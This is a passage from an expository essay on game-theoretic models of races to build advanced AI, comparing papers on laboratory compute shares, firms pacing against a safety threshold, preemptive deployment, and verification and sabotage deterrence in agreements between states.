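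The results depend heavily on this assumption. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only lengthen the exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow development. At three quarters of the assumed productivity, the laboratories would put 95% of their compute into research and the risk would be 89%. If productivity were a quarter higher than assumed, the risk at an unchanged speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing laboratories would respond to the lower risk by raising their research share to 61%, which would bring the risk back up to 66%.

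The racing share of 50% is also an input. Gan uses the same split of compute in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), labels it an assumption, and compares it with estimates for real companies. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, and Anthropic put in about 60% in 2025. Later figures suggest a higher share for Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the company spent at most 27% of its compute budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026. The remainder includes free access and Anthropic's own use of its models, so the research share could be well below 73%. Refitting the model to a racing share of 75% changes the main result little, raising the risk from 75% to 79%.

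The size of the prize matters much more. The racing share determines only the product of $\kappa$ and $\pi$, so Gan has to choose the prize before fitting how much a head start matters. If a head start mattered half as much as in the main case, the laboratories would put 8% of their compute into research, take 29 months and face a 49% risk. If it mattered twice as much, they would race at the 95% limit, take less than 15 months and face an 81% risk. The ratio of joint payoffs would be about 1.7 in the first case and 4.4 in the second.

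Companies may also be less patient than Gan assumes. At a discount rate of 9% a year instead of 3%, a common rule would stop where a month of delay is worth 0.75%. This is the table's no-contest row, with 55 months and a 12% risk. With the race refitted to a 50% share, the payoff ratio would be about 2.7.

### Where the calibration fails

If the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of $\kappa$ makes a 50% research share an equilibrium. A short takeoff packs the same 75% risk into fewer months, so each month spent at a given level is more dangerous and delay adds more risk. With a nine-month takeoff, the extra exposure from a month's delay cancels 6.4 percentage points of its benefit, compared with 2.6 in the main case. The value of a month then peaks at a research share of 16% and falls beyond it. Fitting the racing condition at 50% would find a local minimum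 of a laboratory's payoff instead of a maximum, and a laboratory whose rivals chose 50% would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to race at the limit.

This case is not remote. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan's companion paper on two countries, cites forecasts for the same stretch with medians from 9 to 18 months. Despite the failure, laboratories can still have an incentive to race in a short takeoff. If Gan keeps $\kappa$ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, laboratories facing a nine-month takeoff race at the 95% limit and finish in seven months, with a 77% risk. The common rule would still take 63 months, with a risk of about 10%, and the payoff ratio would be about 3.4.

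The calibration also fails if development is fairly safe. Below a full-speed risk of about 11.8%, discounting and the externality alone push the laboratories past a 50% share, leaving nothing to attribute to the contest. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10%, below that limit. Gan answers that the model's risk should be higher than the surveys' because it is conditional on a full-speed takeoff. That is a fair point, but it doesn't establish how much higher the risk should be.

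The 69-month figure also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, whatever the rule. By month 69, a laboratory would have about 2,900 times its initial compute, so even a 0.06% research share would exceed its entire initial stock. Companies seem unlikely to keep buying chips at that pace if they used almost none of them to improve models. Customers would have to pay for nearly all the chips, but the payoff formula leaves out customer revenue during the takeoff period. If compute grew more slowly, a 0.06% research share would make the takeoff period last far longer than 69 months, and the best common rule would have to be recalculated.

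Gan's study is a single-author working paper, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft. The companion papers share its model and most of its inputs, so their agreement with it isn't independent support. In the model, laboratories choose their research shares once and never revise them. A real laboratory could slow down for a few months, watch whether its rivals did the same, and speed up again if they didn't.

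## Can rivals restrain themselves when they watch each other?

Rivals that meet repeatedly can base each choice on what the others did last time. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two careful companies get 2 each, two racing companies get 1 each, and a company that races against a careful rival gets 3. Suppose the companies play this game once per product generation, with no known last round, and each plans to be careful until the other races, then race forever. Let $\delta$ be the weight a company puts on the next round relative to this one. Staying careful brings 2 per round, while racing brings 3 now and 1 in every later round, a weighted average of $3(1-\delta)+\delta$. Staying careful is therefore at least as good if $\delta$ is 1/2 or more.

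Mutual care is then an equilibrium, unlike in a single round. Racing every round is still an equilibrium, because a company gains nothing from being careful alone. The price of anarchy therefore stays at 2, while the price of stability falls from 2 to 1. Restraint also depends on how quickly the companies notice a breach. If a racer can collect 3 a round for two rounds before its rival reacts, $\delta$ must be at least 0.71.

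Some company leaders say they would hold back if the others did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers fit an assurance game, although neither man had to give anything up to make them.

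### A race against a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, examines when firms could slow down without a government making them do it. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and each sees what the other has done. A firm's capability $A$ is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises by itself at a fixed speed $g$, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits has a positive hazard, which may grow with the distance from the threshold. If the firms pause after crossing the threshold, the danger continues until the threshold catches up.

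Before a disaster, firm $i$ earns profits at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

Each firm's progress raises its own profits at rate $\alpha$ and lowers its rival's at the smaller rate $\beta$. If both go at full speed, each firm's profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$.

The paper focuses on two profiles, or pairs of plans. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms tied at the threshold advance with it at speed $g$, and firms tied slightly above it pause until safety arrives. If one firm falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader makes its best reply, which may be to wait.

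Suppose that firms discount future profits at $r$ = 10% a year, $\alpha-\beta$ is 4%, $g$ is 0.5, and the hazard $\lambda$ is 5% a year everywhere above the threshold. For two firms tied at the threshold, each dollar of current annual profit is worth

$$\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} = \frac{1}{0.08} = 12.5 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda} = \frac{1}{0.11} \approx 9.1$$

with pacing on the left and racing on the right. Pacing is worth 1.375 times as much. At a hazard of 2%, racing is also worth 12.5, so the firms lose nothing by it.

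Whether racing is an equilibrium depends on what a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms slow from full speed to $g$, each loses profit growth of $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, here 2 percentage points a year. A firm that slows alone loses $(1-g)\alpha$, because its rival keeps growing. These two amounts are the paper's cutoffs. Permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold isn't an equilibrium below the lower cutoff, and the racing profile isn't one above the higher cutoff. Between the cutoffs, both profiles are equilibria.

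The figures so far fix only the difference between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which isn't enough to find the higher cutoff. At a hazard of 5%, racing is an equilibrium only if $\alpha$ is at least 10%:

| Equilibrium profiles | α = 6%, β = 2% | α = 12%, β = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| **Only racing** | hazard below 2% | hazard below 2% |
| **Racing and pacing** | 2% to 3% | 2% to 6% |
| **Only pacing** | above 3% | above 6% |

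Firms in the right-hand column hurt each other more, so they can get stuck racing at hazards where firms in the left-hand column would slow down. If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

These are Markov perfect equilibria, meaning subgame-perfect equilibria in which choices depend only on current capability and safety levels. Subgame perfection matters in the left-hand column. A firm that slows down from a tie doesn't avoid any danger, because its rival keeps racing and is then above the threshold. Two firms that would each race whatever happens are therefore in a Nash equilibrium even at a hazard of 5%. But a firm that was ahead could avoid the 5% hazard by slowing down for a while, losing only 3%. Its plan to race whatever happens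 therefore isn't credible, and the racing profile isn't subgame-perfect.

Faster safety progress also makes restraint easier, because pacing then gives up less growth. If $g$ rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the higher cutoff in the right-hand column would fall from 6% to 3%, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 5%.

Restraint can come too late, however. Suppose the firms in the example have raced for six years before they consider pausing. Safety would need another six years to catch up, during which they would still face the hazard and their profits wouldn't grow. Racing forever is then worth slightly more to them than pausing, so they race on even under the pacing profile.

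### Is pacing the best the firms could do?

The figure of 1.375 compares only two profiles, so it isn't necessarily the price of anarchy. With $\alpha$ at 12% and $\beta$ at 8%, the firms together get 18.2 from racing and 25 from pacing. If one raced and the other stopped for good, their total would be 37.7, because a firm far ahead of its rival is extremely profitable. No subgame-perfect equilibrium is worse than racing, since a firm in a tie can guarantee itself the racing payoff by racing. The price of anarchy is therefore at least 37.7/18.2, or about 2.1.

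The firm that stopped would get only 4.3 of the 37.7, so it would agree only if the other paid it. More troublingly, this plan carries a 5% risk of disaster every year, so a disaster is certain eventually. The firms prefer it because they discount the distant future and count only their own profits. In this case, a benchmark based on the firms' welfare ranks the more dangerous plan above pacing.

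At low hazards, the firms' ratio can be 1. When $\alpha$ is 6%, $\beta$ is 2% and the hazard is 1%, racing from a tie at the threshold is the only subgame-perfect outcome. No other path gives the firms a higher total, so they lose nothing by competing, although their race also ends in disaster eventually.

Between the cutoffs, firms can sometimes do better by taking turns than by pacing. One races while the other waits, then they swap, and if either departs from the schedule, both race permanently. This works only if a firm's profits grow faster during its own turn than discounting and the hazard reduce their expected value. With $\alpha$ at 16% and $\beta$ at 12%, each firm can get more than 16.7 by taking turns, compared with 12.5 from pacing.

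### How much danger can an equilibrium contain?

Many more equilibria are possible when firms can base their choices on the whole history. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. The limit holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if $r$ exceeds $\alpha$, $g$ exceeds 1/2, and the firms start tied at the threshold.

The proof begins with the payoff a firm can secure by racing. It may be able to secure more by pausing first, because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster and can wait for safety. This higher guarantee also applies at later dates, which makes pausing now more attractive and raises the guarantee again. These increases approach a limit. If a path is so dangerous that the firms' average payoff must fall below that limit, it can't be an equilibrium.

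The limit can be weak. With $\alpha$ at 6%, $\beta$ at 2%, $r$ at 10%, a $g$ of 0.9 and a hazard of 50% a year, the guarantee rises from about 1.8 to 2.2, while pacing would be worth 15.6. Two firms that race from the start have a 99.3% chance of disaster within ten years, and the formula allows up to 99.2%. It therefore rules out an immediate, permanent race, but not necessarily an equilibrium in which the race starts a few months later, if one exists.

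### Progress that rivals can't see

Companies often use a model internally before they release it. The paper represents this with a lag $L$ before capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous. During the lag, a firm can speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. Firms keep pacing only if the lag is short enough to make secretly speeding up unprofitable.

For $\alpha$ = 12% and $\beta$ = 8%, the formula gives a maximum lag of about 15 years at a hazard of 5%, 1.6 years at 2.5%, and four months at 2.1%. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. The long lags partly reflect the slow growth in this example. If profits, discounting and the hazard all moved ten times as fast, the 15-year lag would shrink to a year and a half.

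Once the effective hazard reaches the higher cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium no matter how long the lag is. A firm that rose above the threshold would lose more from the danger than it gained in profits, so its rival needn't watch it or threaten to retaliate. Monitoring affects whether pacing is an equilibrium only when the hazard is between the two cutoffs. Monitoring also doesn't rule out the bad outcome, because racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag.

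### When a firm that stops can't start again

Observation also helps in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, but there it doesn't bring the firms to the best joint outcome. Each firm develops at full speed until it stops permanently. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier further, so it ends once both have stopped.

In one of their examples, put in annual terms, development raises the value of a firm's product at a rate of 30% a year. It also wins customers from the rival, and a firm one year ahead has 73% of the market. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year. If the firms acted together, they would stop after one year, when the hazard reached 30%, because customers who switch between them add nothing to their total. A firm tied with its rival, however, gains another 50% a year from those customers, so it wants to continue until the hazard reaches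 80%, which takes about three and a half years.

No subgame-perfect equilibrium goes beyond that point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and then have no reason to continue either. But no equilibrium stops before year 1.9. In one equilibrium, both firms stop after three and a half years, by which time the probability of disaster is 78%, compared with 22% under the best joint plan. At a discount rate of 10%, the joint plan is worth about 1.45 times as much to the firms.

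If a firm is slow to notice that its rival has stopped, the result can be far worse. The firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. Faster detection can then make matters worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before it stops too. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

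### Deploying at an expected loss

David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players are close to being able to deploy AGI, and the first to do so pays a cost $I$. With probability $\pi$ the system is safe and yields a prize $V$, of which the other player gets a share $S$. Otherwise each player loses $D$. The payoffs for leading and following are

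$$\text{leader: } (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad \text{follower: } S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

Since the shared loss cancels out of this comparison, a player prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds

$$\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

Suppose the winner takes everything, so $S$ is 0, and let $\pi$ be 0.8, $I$ be 10 and $D$ be 100. This threshold is then 12.5. A player would need a prize of at least 37.5 to expect a profit from deploying, and a planner who counts both players' losses would wait for a prize of 62.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region" because a player there deploys at an expected loss. If $D$ doubles, the top of the region rises to 62.5 and the bottom stays at 12.5.

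At a prize of 25, the leader expects −10 and the follower −20. But if nobody deploys, both get 0. Suppose that a coin toss decides who is first if both try at once:

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −20, −10 |
| **A deploys** | −10, −20 | −15, −15 |

A does better by trying to deploy if B deploys and by waiting if B waits. This is an assurance game, in which mutual waiting is an equilibrium. Tan's model doesn't produce this result because it treats the rival's acceleration as the default, so a player only chooses between leading and following.

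Waiting is hard to sustain, however, if the prize keeps rising and the chance of a safe system stays the same. At any prize above 37.5, deploying is profitable even if the rival would have waited. A player who expects its rival to deploy at that point, leaving it with −20, would rather deploy slightly earlier at a small loss. The rival can reason the same way and deploy earlier still, and so on down to a prize of 12.5, where leading and following are equally bad. Tan's threshold can therefore be interpreted as the point where this preemption ends, although the paper derives it by comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment and doesn't solve the game over time.

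More time for safety research could weaken this chain. If waiting raised the chance of a safe system from 80% to 95%, the planner's threshold would fall from 62.5 to about 21, so deploying at a prize of 25 would be worthwhile for the two players together.

### Why do the models disagree?

A disaster hurts both players in all three models, so the shared loss can't explain why they reach different conclusions about restraint. The main differences are these:

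| | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Fudenberg and Koh | Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What a player sees** | The rival's progress, at once or after a lag | Whether the rival has stopped, at once or after a delay | The rival's acceleration is assumed |
| **What it can reverse** | It can slow down and speed up again | It can't restart after stopping | It can't undo a deployment |
| **What the laggard gets** | Smaller profits and a chance to catch up | Smaller profits | Almost nothing |

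The most important difference is whether a player can respond in time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that speeds up gains its lead gradually, so its rival can start racing before the lead becomes large. That prospect makes speeding up less attractive. In Tan's model, the first deployment settles the race, so the other player has nothing left to win by the time it could retaliate.

A change that is reassuring in one model can therefore be alarming in another. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while a rival is clearly years from deployment. But as the rival nears deployment, the same information may cause a "breakout", in which the player who is behind rushes out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

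Much of this pressure arises because the winner takes the whole prize. If the follower in the numerical example received 40% of the prize, the preemption threshold would rise from 12.5 to 62.5, the same as the planner's. With an equal split, neither rival would want to go first, however large the prize, because only the leader pays the cost of deployment.

A company that thinks it can always catch up within a few months has reason to match its rivals' restraint and see whether it lasts. If it thinks a single deployment will decide everything, watching its rivals mainly helps it choose when to go first.

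## What changes when the players are states?

If a company breaks an agreement with a rival, the rival can sue it, and a government can fine them both. No court can enforce an agreement between the United States and China, so it lasts only as long as both prefer to keep it. Governments compete for security as well as profit, so a state that loses a race may fear that its rival could disarm it, whereas a company would lose customers. States can also sabotage or bomb each other's data centres. If a technology escapes control or a war breaks out, the harm also reaches countries that never took part in the race.

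These differences change the payoffs, and researchers disagree about how.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. AGI is certain to be built. The country that builds it first gets $A$, and the other gets a smaller amount $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to $x$. If at least one accelerates, each country also loses $c$ because of the extra danger, whoever wins.

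A country that accelerates alone therefore gains $(\tfrac12 - x)(A-B)$ from its better chance and loses $c$. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

$$\left(\tfrac12 - x\right)(A-B) > c$$

and an assurance game if $c$ is larger. Despite the study's title, the model allows both. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium either way, because once the rival accelerates, a country bears $c$ whatever it does.

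Suppose that $A$ is 10, $B$ is 2 and $x$ is 0.2, so that accelerating alone gains 2.4 before the danger counts. The two countries together get 12 if neither accelerates and $12-2c$ otherwise:

| Cost of the danger to each country | Equilibria | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | Both accelerate | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **3** | Both accelerate, or neither does | 2 | 1 |
| **5** | Both accelerate, or neither does | 6 | 1 |

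More danger always raises the price of anarchy here. But once $c$ passes 2.4, the price of stability drops to 1, because trust alone could then prevent the loss. The trust required falls as the danger grows. A country needs to be 80% sure that its rival will show restraint when $c$ is 3, but only 48% sure when $c$ is 5.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again every round, with a probability $q$ that AGI arrives in each. Until it does, each country earns $C$ per round if neither accelerates and $D$ if both do, while a country that accelerates alone earns $F$. Suppose both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. This restraint holds if

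$$c + \frac{1-q}{q}(C-D) > q\left(\tfrac12-x\right)(A-B) + (1-q)(F-D)$$

The left side is what a cheat gives up by starting a permanent race, and the right side is what it gains before its rival responds. If the interim earnings are all equal, the condition becomes $c > q(\tfrac12-x)(A-B)$. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, $c$ has to exceed only 0.24 in the example, instead of 2.4, because a cheat profits from its head start only if AGI arrives before the other country reacts. So when $c$ is 2, repetition lowers the price of stability from 1.5 to 1, though the price of anarchy stays at 1.5.

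That depends on each country seeing what its rival does. If countries instead fix their pace until AGI arrives, they can cooperate in a dilemma only if developing carefully earns more in the meantime than accelerating alone. With $c$ at 2 and $q$ at 10%, it has to earn at least 0.044 more per round. It could easily earn less, since a country that accelerates alone may sell better products.

Root (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND. Root models a one-shot game between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the most growth, but sabotage is the dominant strategy for both. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the incentives worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes cumulative risks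 such as misuse and loss of control.

### Can self-interest favour a pause?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race. They assume that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions are strong reasons not to race. A nuclear-armed rival about to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack before the project is finished. AI would have to improve extremely fast to give such a sudden advantage, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. And whoever controlled such a system could overpower their own government as well as foreign ones.

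They conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from mutual racing, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. The price of anarchy is 10 and the price of stability is 1. Restraint is the better choice for a state that is more than about 11% sure its rival will hold back, which supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect.

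In a much less comforting example from the same paper, a state thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and it considers a rival's superintelligence as bad as extinction. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival will build one if it holds back, so it builds. This is also an assurance game, because the state would hold back if it were certain that the rival would too. But it would have to be more than 90% sure. Two states could therefore fully agree with Katzke and Futerman about the structure of the game and still race.

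*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) calculates how bad a catastrophe has to be before pausing becomes rational. Two states each choose to race or pause, and one of them wins. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe, in which each state loses $C$, has a 15% chance of happening if the winner raced and no chance if it paused. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability and on a parameter $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is small, the faster state almost always wins.

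For two equal states with $W=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, racing against a pausing rival raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Their formulas then give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, C | Equilibria | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Both race | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| **2** | Both race, or both pause | 4 | 1 |
| **5** | Both race, or both pause | undefined | 1 |
| **10** | Both pause | 1 | 1 |

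The equilibria change when $C$ is about 1.6 and again when it is about 8.9. Above the higher value, a state would pause even if its rival raced. That never happens in the RAND model, where one accelerating country creates the danger regardless of who wins. In this model, a state that pauses alone still has an 18% chance of winning, and its victory would be safe. The two models give different results for very dangerous technology because they make different assumptions about whether one country's caution can prevent a disaster.

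A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier. If $W$ is 0.7 instead of 1, the two figures fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling $\sigma$ while $W$ stays at 1 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret $\sigma$ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their formula, so it measures luck instead. When luck matters more, cutting safety gives less of an advantage.

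The model favors moratoriums in one respect, because one state still wins the full prize even if both pause, so the pair loses nothing by pausing. If a real moratorium postponed the benefits for decades, $C$ would have to be higher to justify it. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that governments see the cost of losing control as rising. That evidence may show the direction of change, but it doesn't show whether any government puts $C$ above 1.6.

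### When one country is behind

A lead changes who takes the risks. Suppose that in this last model $C$ is 2 and one state would win 88% of the time if both were equally careful. The leader then pauses no matter what its rival does, and the laggard races because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The risk of catastrophe is 5.7%, compared with 15% if both raced, and both ratios are 1.4.

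*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), looks more closely at such laggards. In its model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by $e$, the enmity between the two states, which is less than 1. A state that fully masters the technology can deploy it without danger.

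A simplified case shows why a laggard might gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 19% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and a 70% chance of failing and losing later. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and losing the race as a loss of $e$, its expected loss is $0.11 + 0.7e$ if it deploys and $e$ if it waits. It therefore deploys if $e$ is above about 0.37. If it caught up with the leader, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, with a disaster risk of perhaps 1%.

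So when enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of success with its current technology, a close race is safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous by giving it something worth deploying. Stafford and colleagues advise other countries to be cautious about helping the laggard catch up or the leader pull away, and suggest that reducing enmity may be more effective. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk, at least in the safest equilibrium, the one they study.

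They also find that safer technology can make a disaster more likely. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, suppose deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%. Neither state then deploys anything while one is ahead, and if they draw level, they choose the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Safety research that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes the race more dangerous overall. Lowering the risk further does help, because the states are already deploying their most powerful version and can't become more reckless.

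What states know about each other also matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between teams, such knowledge could make a disaster more likely. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) traces the danger of public knowledge to the assumption that the slightest lead decides the race. Its own model includes luck, so a small lead makes victory more likely rather than certain.

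Public knowledge of each state's capability has two opposite effects. It makes states compete less when they are far apart and cut corners on safety when they are close. The second effect is stronger if a tiny lead is decisive. As luck matters more, cutting corners achieves less, so states that know where they stand spend more on safety unless they are nearly level. States that know only their own capability can't rule out a close race, so they keep taking risks. Public knowledge is therefore often safer in a less decisive race.

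Emery and colleagues also find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's AI can cause harm too. The loser is usually the weaker state, which has cut more corners, and each state relies on the other's safety work instead of doing its own.

### How long can an agreement hold?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks how much time a country would have to respond if its rival secretly broke an agreement to pause. The leader is six months ahead of the follower, and both stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower can advance through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which is called diffusion. Diffusion accounts for 81% of its progress at first but fades as the gap closes, so a follower that cheated from the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, rather than six. The leader's response window is those 12 months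 minus the time it takes to restart its own research.

The window shrinks even if both countries comply. They keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret project that begins later has more computing power from the start but the same gap to close. After 12 months of compliance, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after 24 months it could do so in 5.7 months.

To see what this does to the incentives, take the payoffs in Gan's example. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that advances without an answer gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Now let inspectors discover a secret project at a rate of $m$ per month. If they find it within the window $w$, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only 1. The chance that they miss it is $e^{-mw}$, so complying is at least as good as cheating if

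$$2.5 \ge 3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1\,(1-e^{-mw}) \quad\text{or}\quad mw \ge \ln\frac{2.2}{1.5} \approx 0.383$$

A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, but halving the window for discovery doubles the monitoring required. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by $27m$, and neither country will accept a loss of more than 1.5, which is what it gains from the agreement compared with a race. The loss from the monitoring needed for deterrence reaches that limit when the window is 6.9 months long, in month 18.9 of the pause.

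With no delay in restarting, the cost eats away at the benefit long before then:

| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring cost per country | Payoff per country | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.64 | 1.5 |
| **12** | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.9 |
| **18** | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 | 2.4 |
| **24** | 5.7 months | 1.80, which both refuse | 1 | 2.5 |

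The benchmark is a pause that both countries keep without paying for inspections. The price of anarchy is 2.5 at every date because mutual racing is always an equilibrium.

Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last until month 31.8, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If the countries also verified that the follower did as much safety research as the leader, cooperation would be safer and therefore more valuable, so the agreement could last until month 25.5. When rivals are more alike, there is less time before the follower catches up. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

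These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and more realistic inputs may be less favourable. In Gan's takeoff scenario, a race between the two countries from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. In a much milder scenario, where racing carries a 28% risk, the countries have less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only a few days.

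Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the calibration, a leader that waited out the full 36 months after the follower cheated would still finish first. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat. However, the monitoring cost covers only resources, and inspections can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on arms control research, describe this exposure as a major reason why arms control treaties are rare. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect than most weapons programmes, because it would need enormous data centres that rivals can already see. That may change if developers learn to train such systems on smaller or scattered clusters.

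### Deterrence by sabotage

Instead of restarting its own research, a country could respond to a rival that races by threatening to wreck the rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a deterrent of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and named it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their idea is that no state will bid for dominance if it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

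In the original prisoner's dilemma, a country that races against a careful rival gets 3 instead of the 2 from mutual care. Suppose the rival always detects this and launches a cyberattack that works half the time. If the attack works, the racer gets 0 and the attacker gets the 2 it would have had from mutual care. Racing alone then yields 1.5 on average, less than the 2 from mutual care, so mutual care becomes an equilibrium. The price of stability falls from 2 to 1, and if nobody makes a mistake, no attack takes place.

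But the threat has to be believable. Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of starting a war in which each country loses 10, an expected loss of 0.5. A careful country that has already fallen too far behind to race gets 0 if it does nothing and expects 1 minus 0.5, or 0.5, if it attacks, so it attacks. If it would lose more than 20 in the war, it would rather do nothing, and a rival that knows this can race safely. Katzke and Futerman point out that an attacker might expect a limited cyber or conventional attack to stay limited. That expectation makes the threat more believable, but it also makes a real attack more likely.

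States can also misread each other. Critics of *Superintelligence Strategy* doubt that its proposal meets the conditions for deterrence, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. If there is a 20% chance that one country attacks a careful rival by mistake, and the loss from war is the original 10, the expected loss from war is only 0.2 for the two countries together. That leaves them with 3.8 instead of 4, so by their own reckoning the deterrent is well worth having.

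Other countries may disagree. If the war would cause the rest of the world a loss of 200, a 20% chance of a mistaken attack and a 5% chance that it escalates give them an expected loss of 2. Total welfare is then 1.8, which is less than the 2 that the rivals would get by racing. Sabotage could still be the better option if the race put other countries in as much danger, but the two states making the threats have no reason to check whether it does.

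## When does the ratio mislead?

In the last example, threats of sabotage left the two rival states better off by their own measure, yet could leave the world worse off than a race. These comparisons use different welfare functions, and a price of anarchy means little until people agree on one. It also requires payoffs that we can add across players, a meaningful zero, an optimum above zero, a fixed set of players, and known payoffs. AI developers and states meet these conditions much less well than Pigou's drivers do. The drivers come close to meeting them all, because they all lose the same thing, minutes, and a trip of zero minutes would be no loss.

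### Moving the zero

In the assurance game, two careful companies get 4 each and two racing companies get 1 each. Now add 10 to every payoff, perhaps because each company also owns an unrelated business that earns 10 whatever happens to its AI. Against a careful rival, a company now gets 14 from being careful and 13 from racing, where it used to get 4 and 3. The gap between its options is still 1, and the same holds against a racing rival, so the companies behave exactly as before. The ratio changes anyway:

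| Change to every payoff | Total if both are careful | Total if both race | Price of anarchy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Add 10** | 28 | 22 | 1.27 | 6 |
| **Subtract 1** | 6 | 0 | undefined | 6 |

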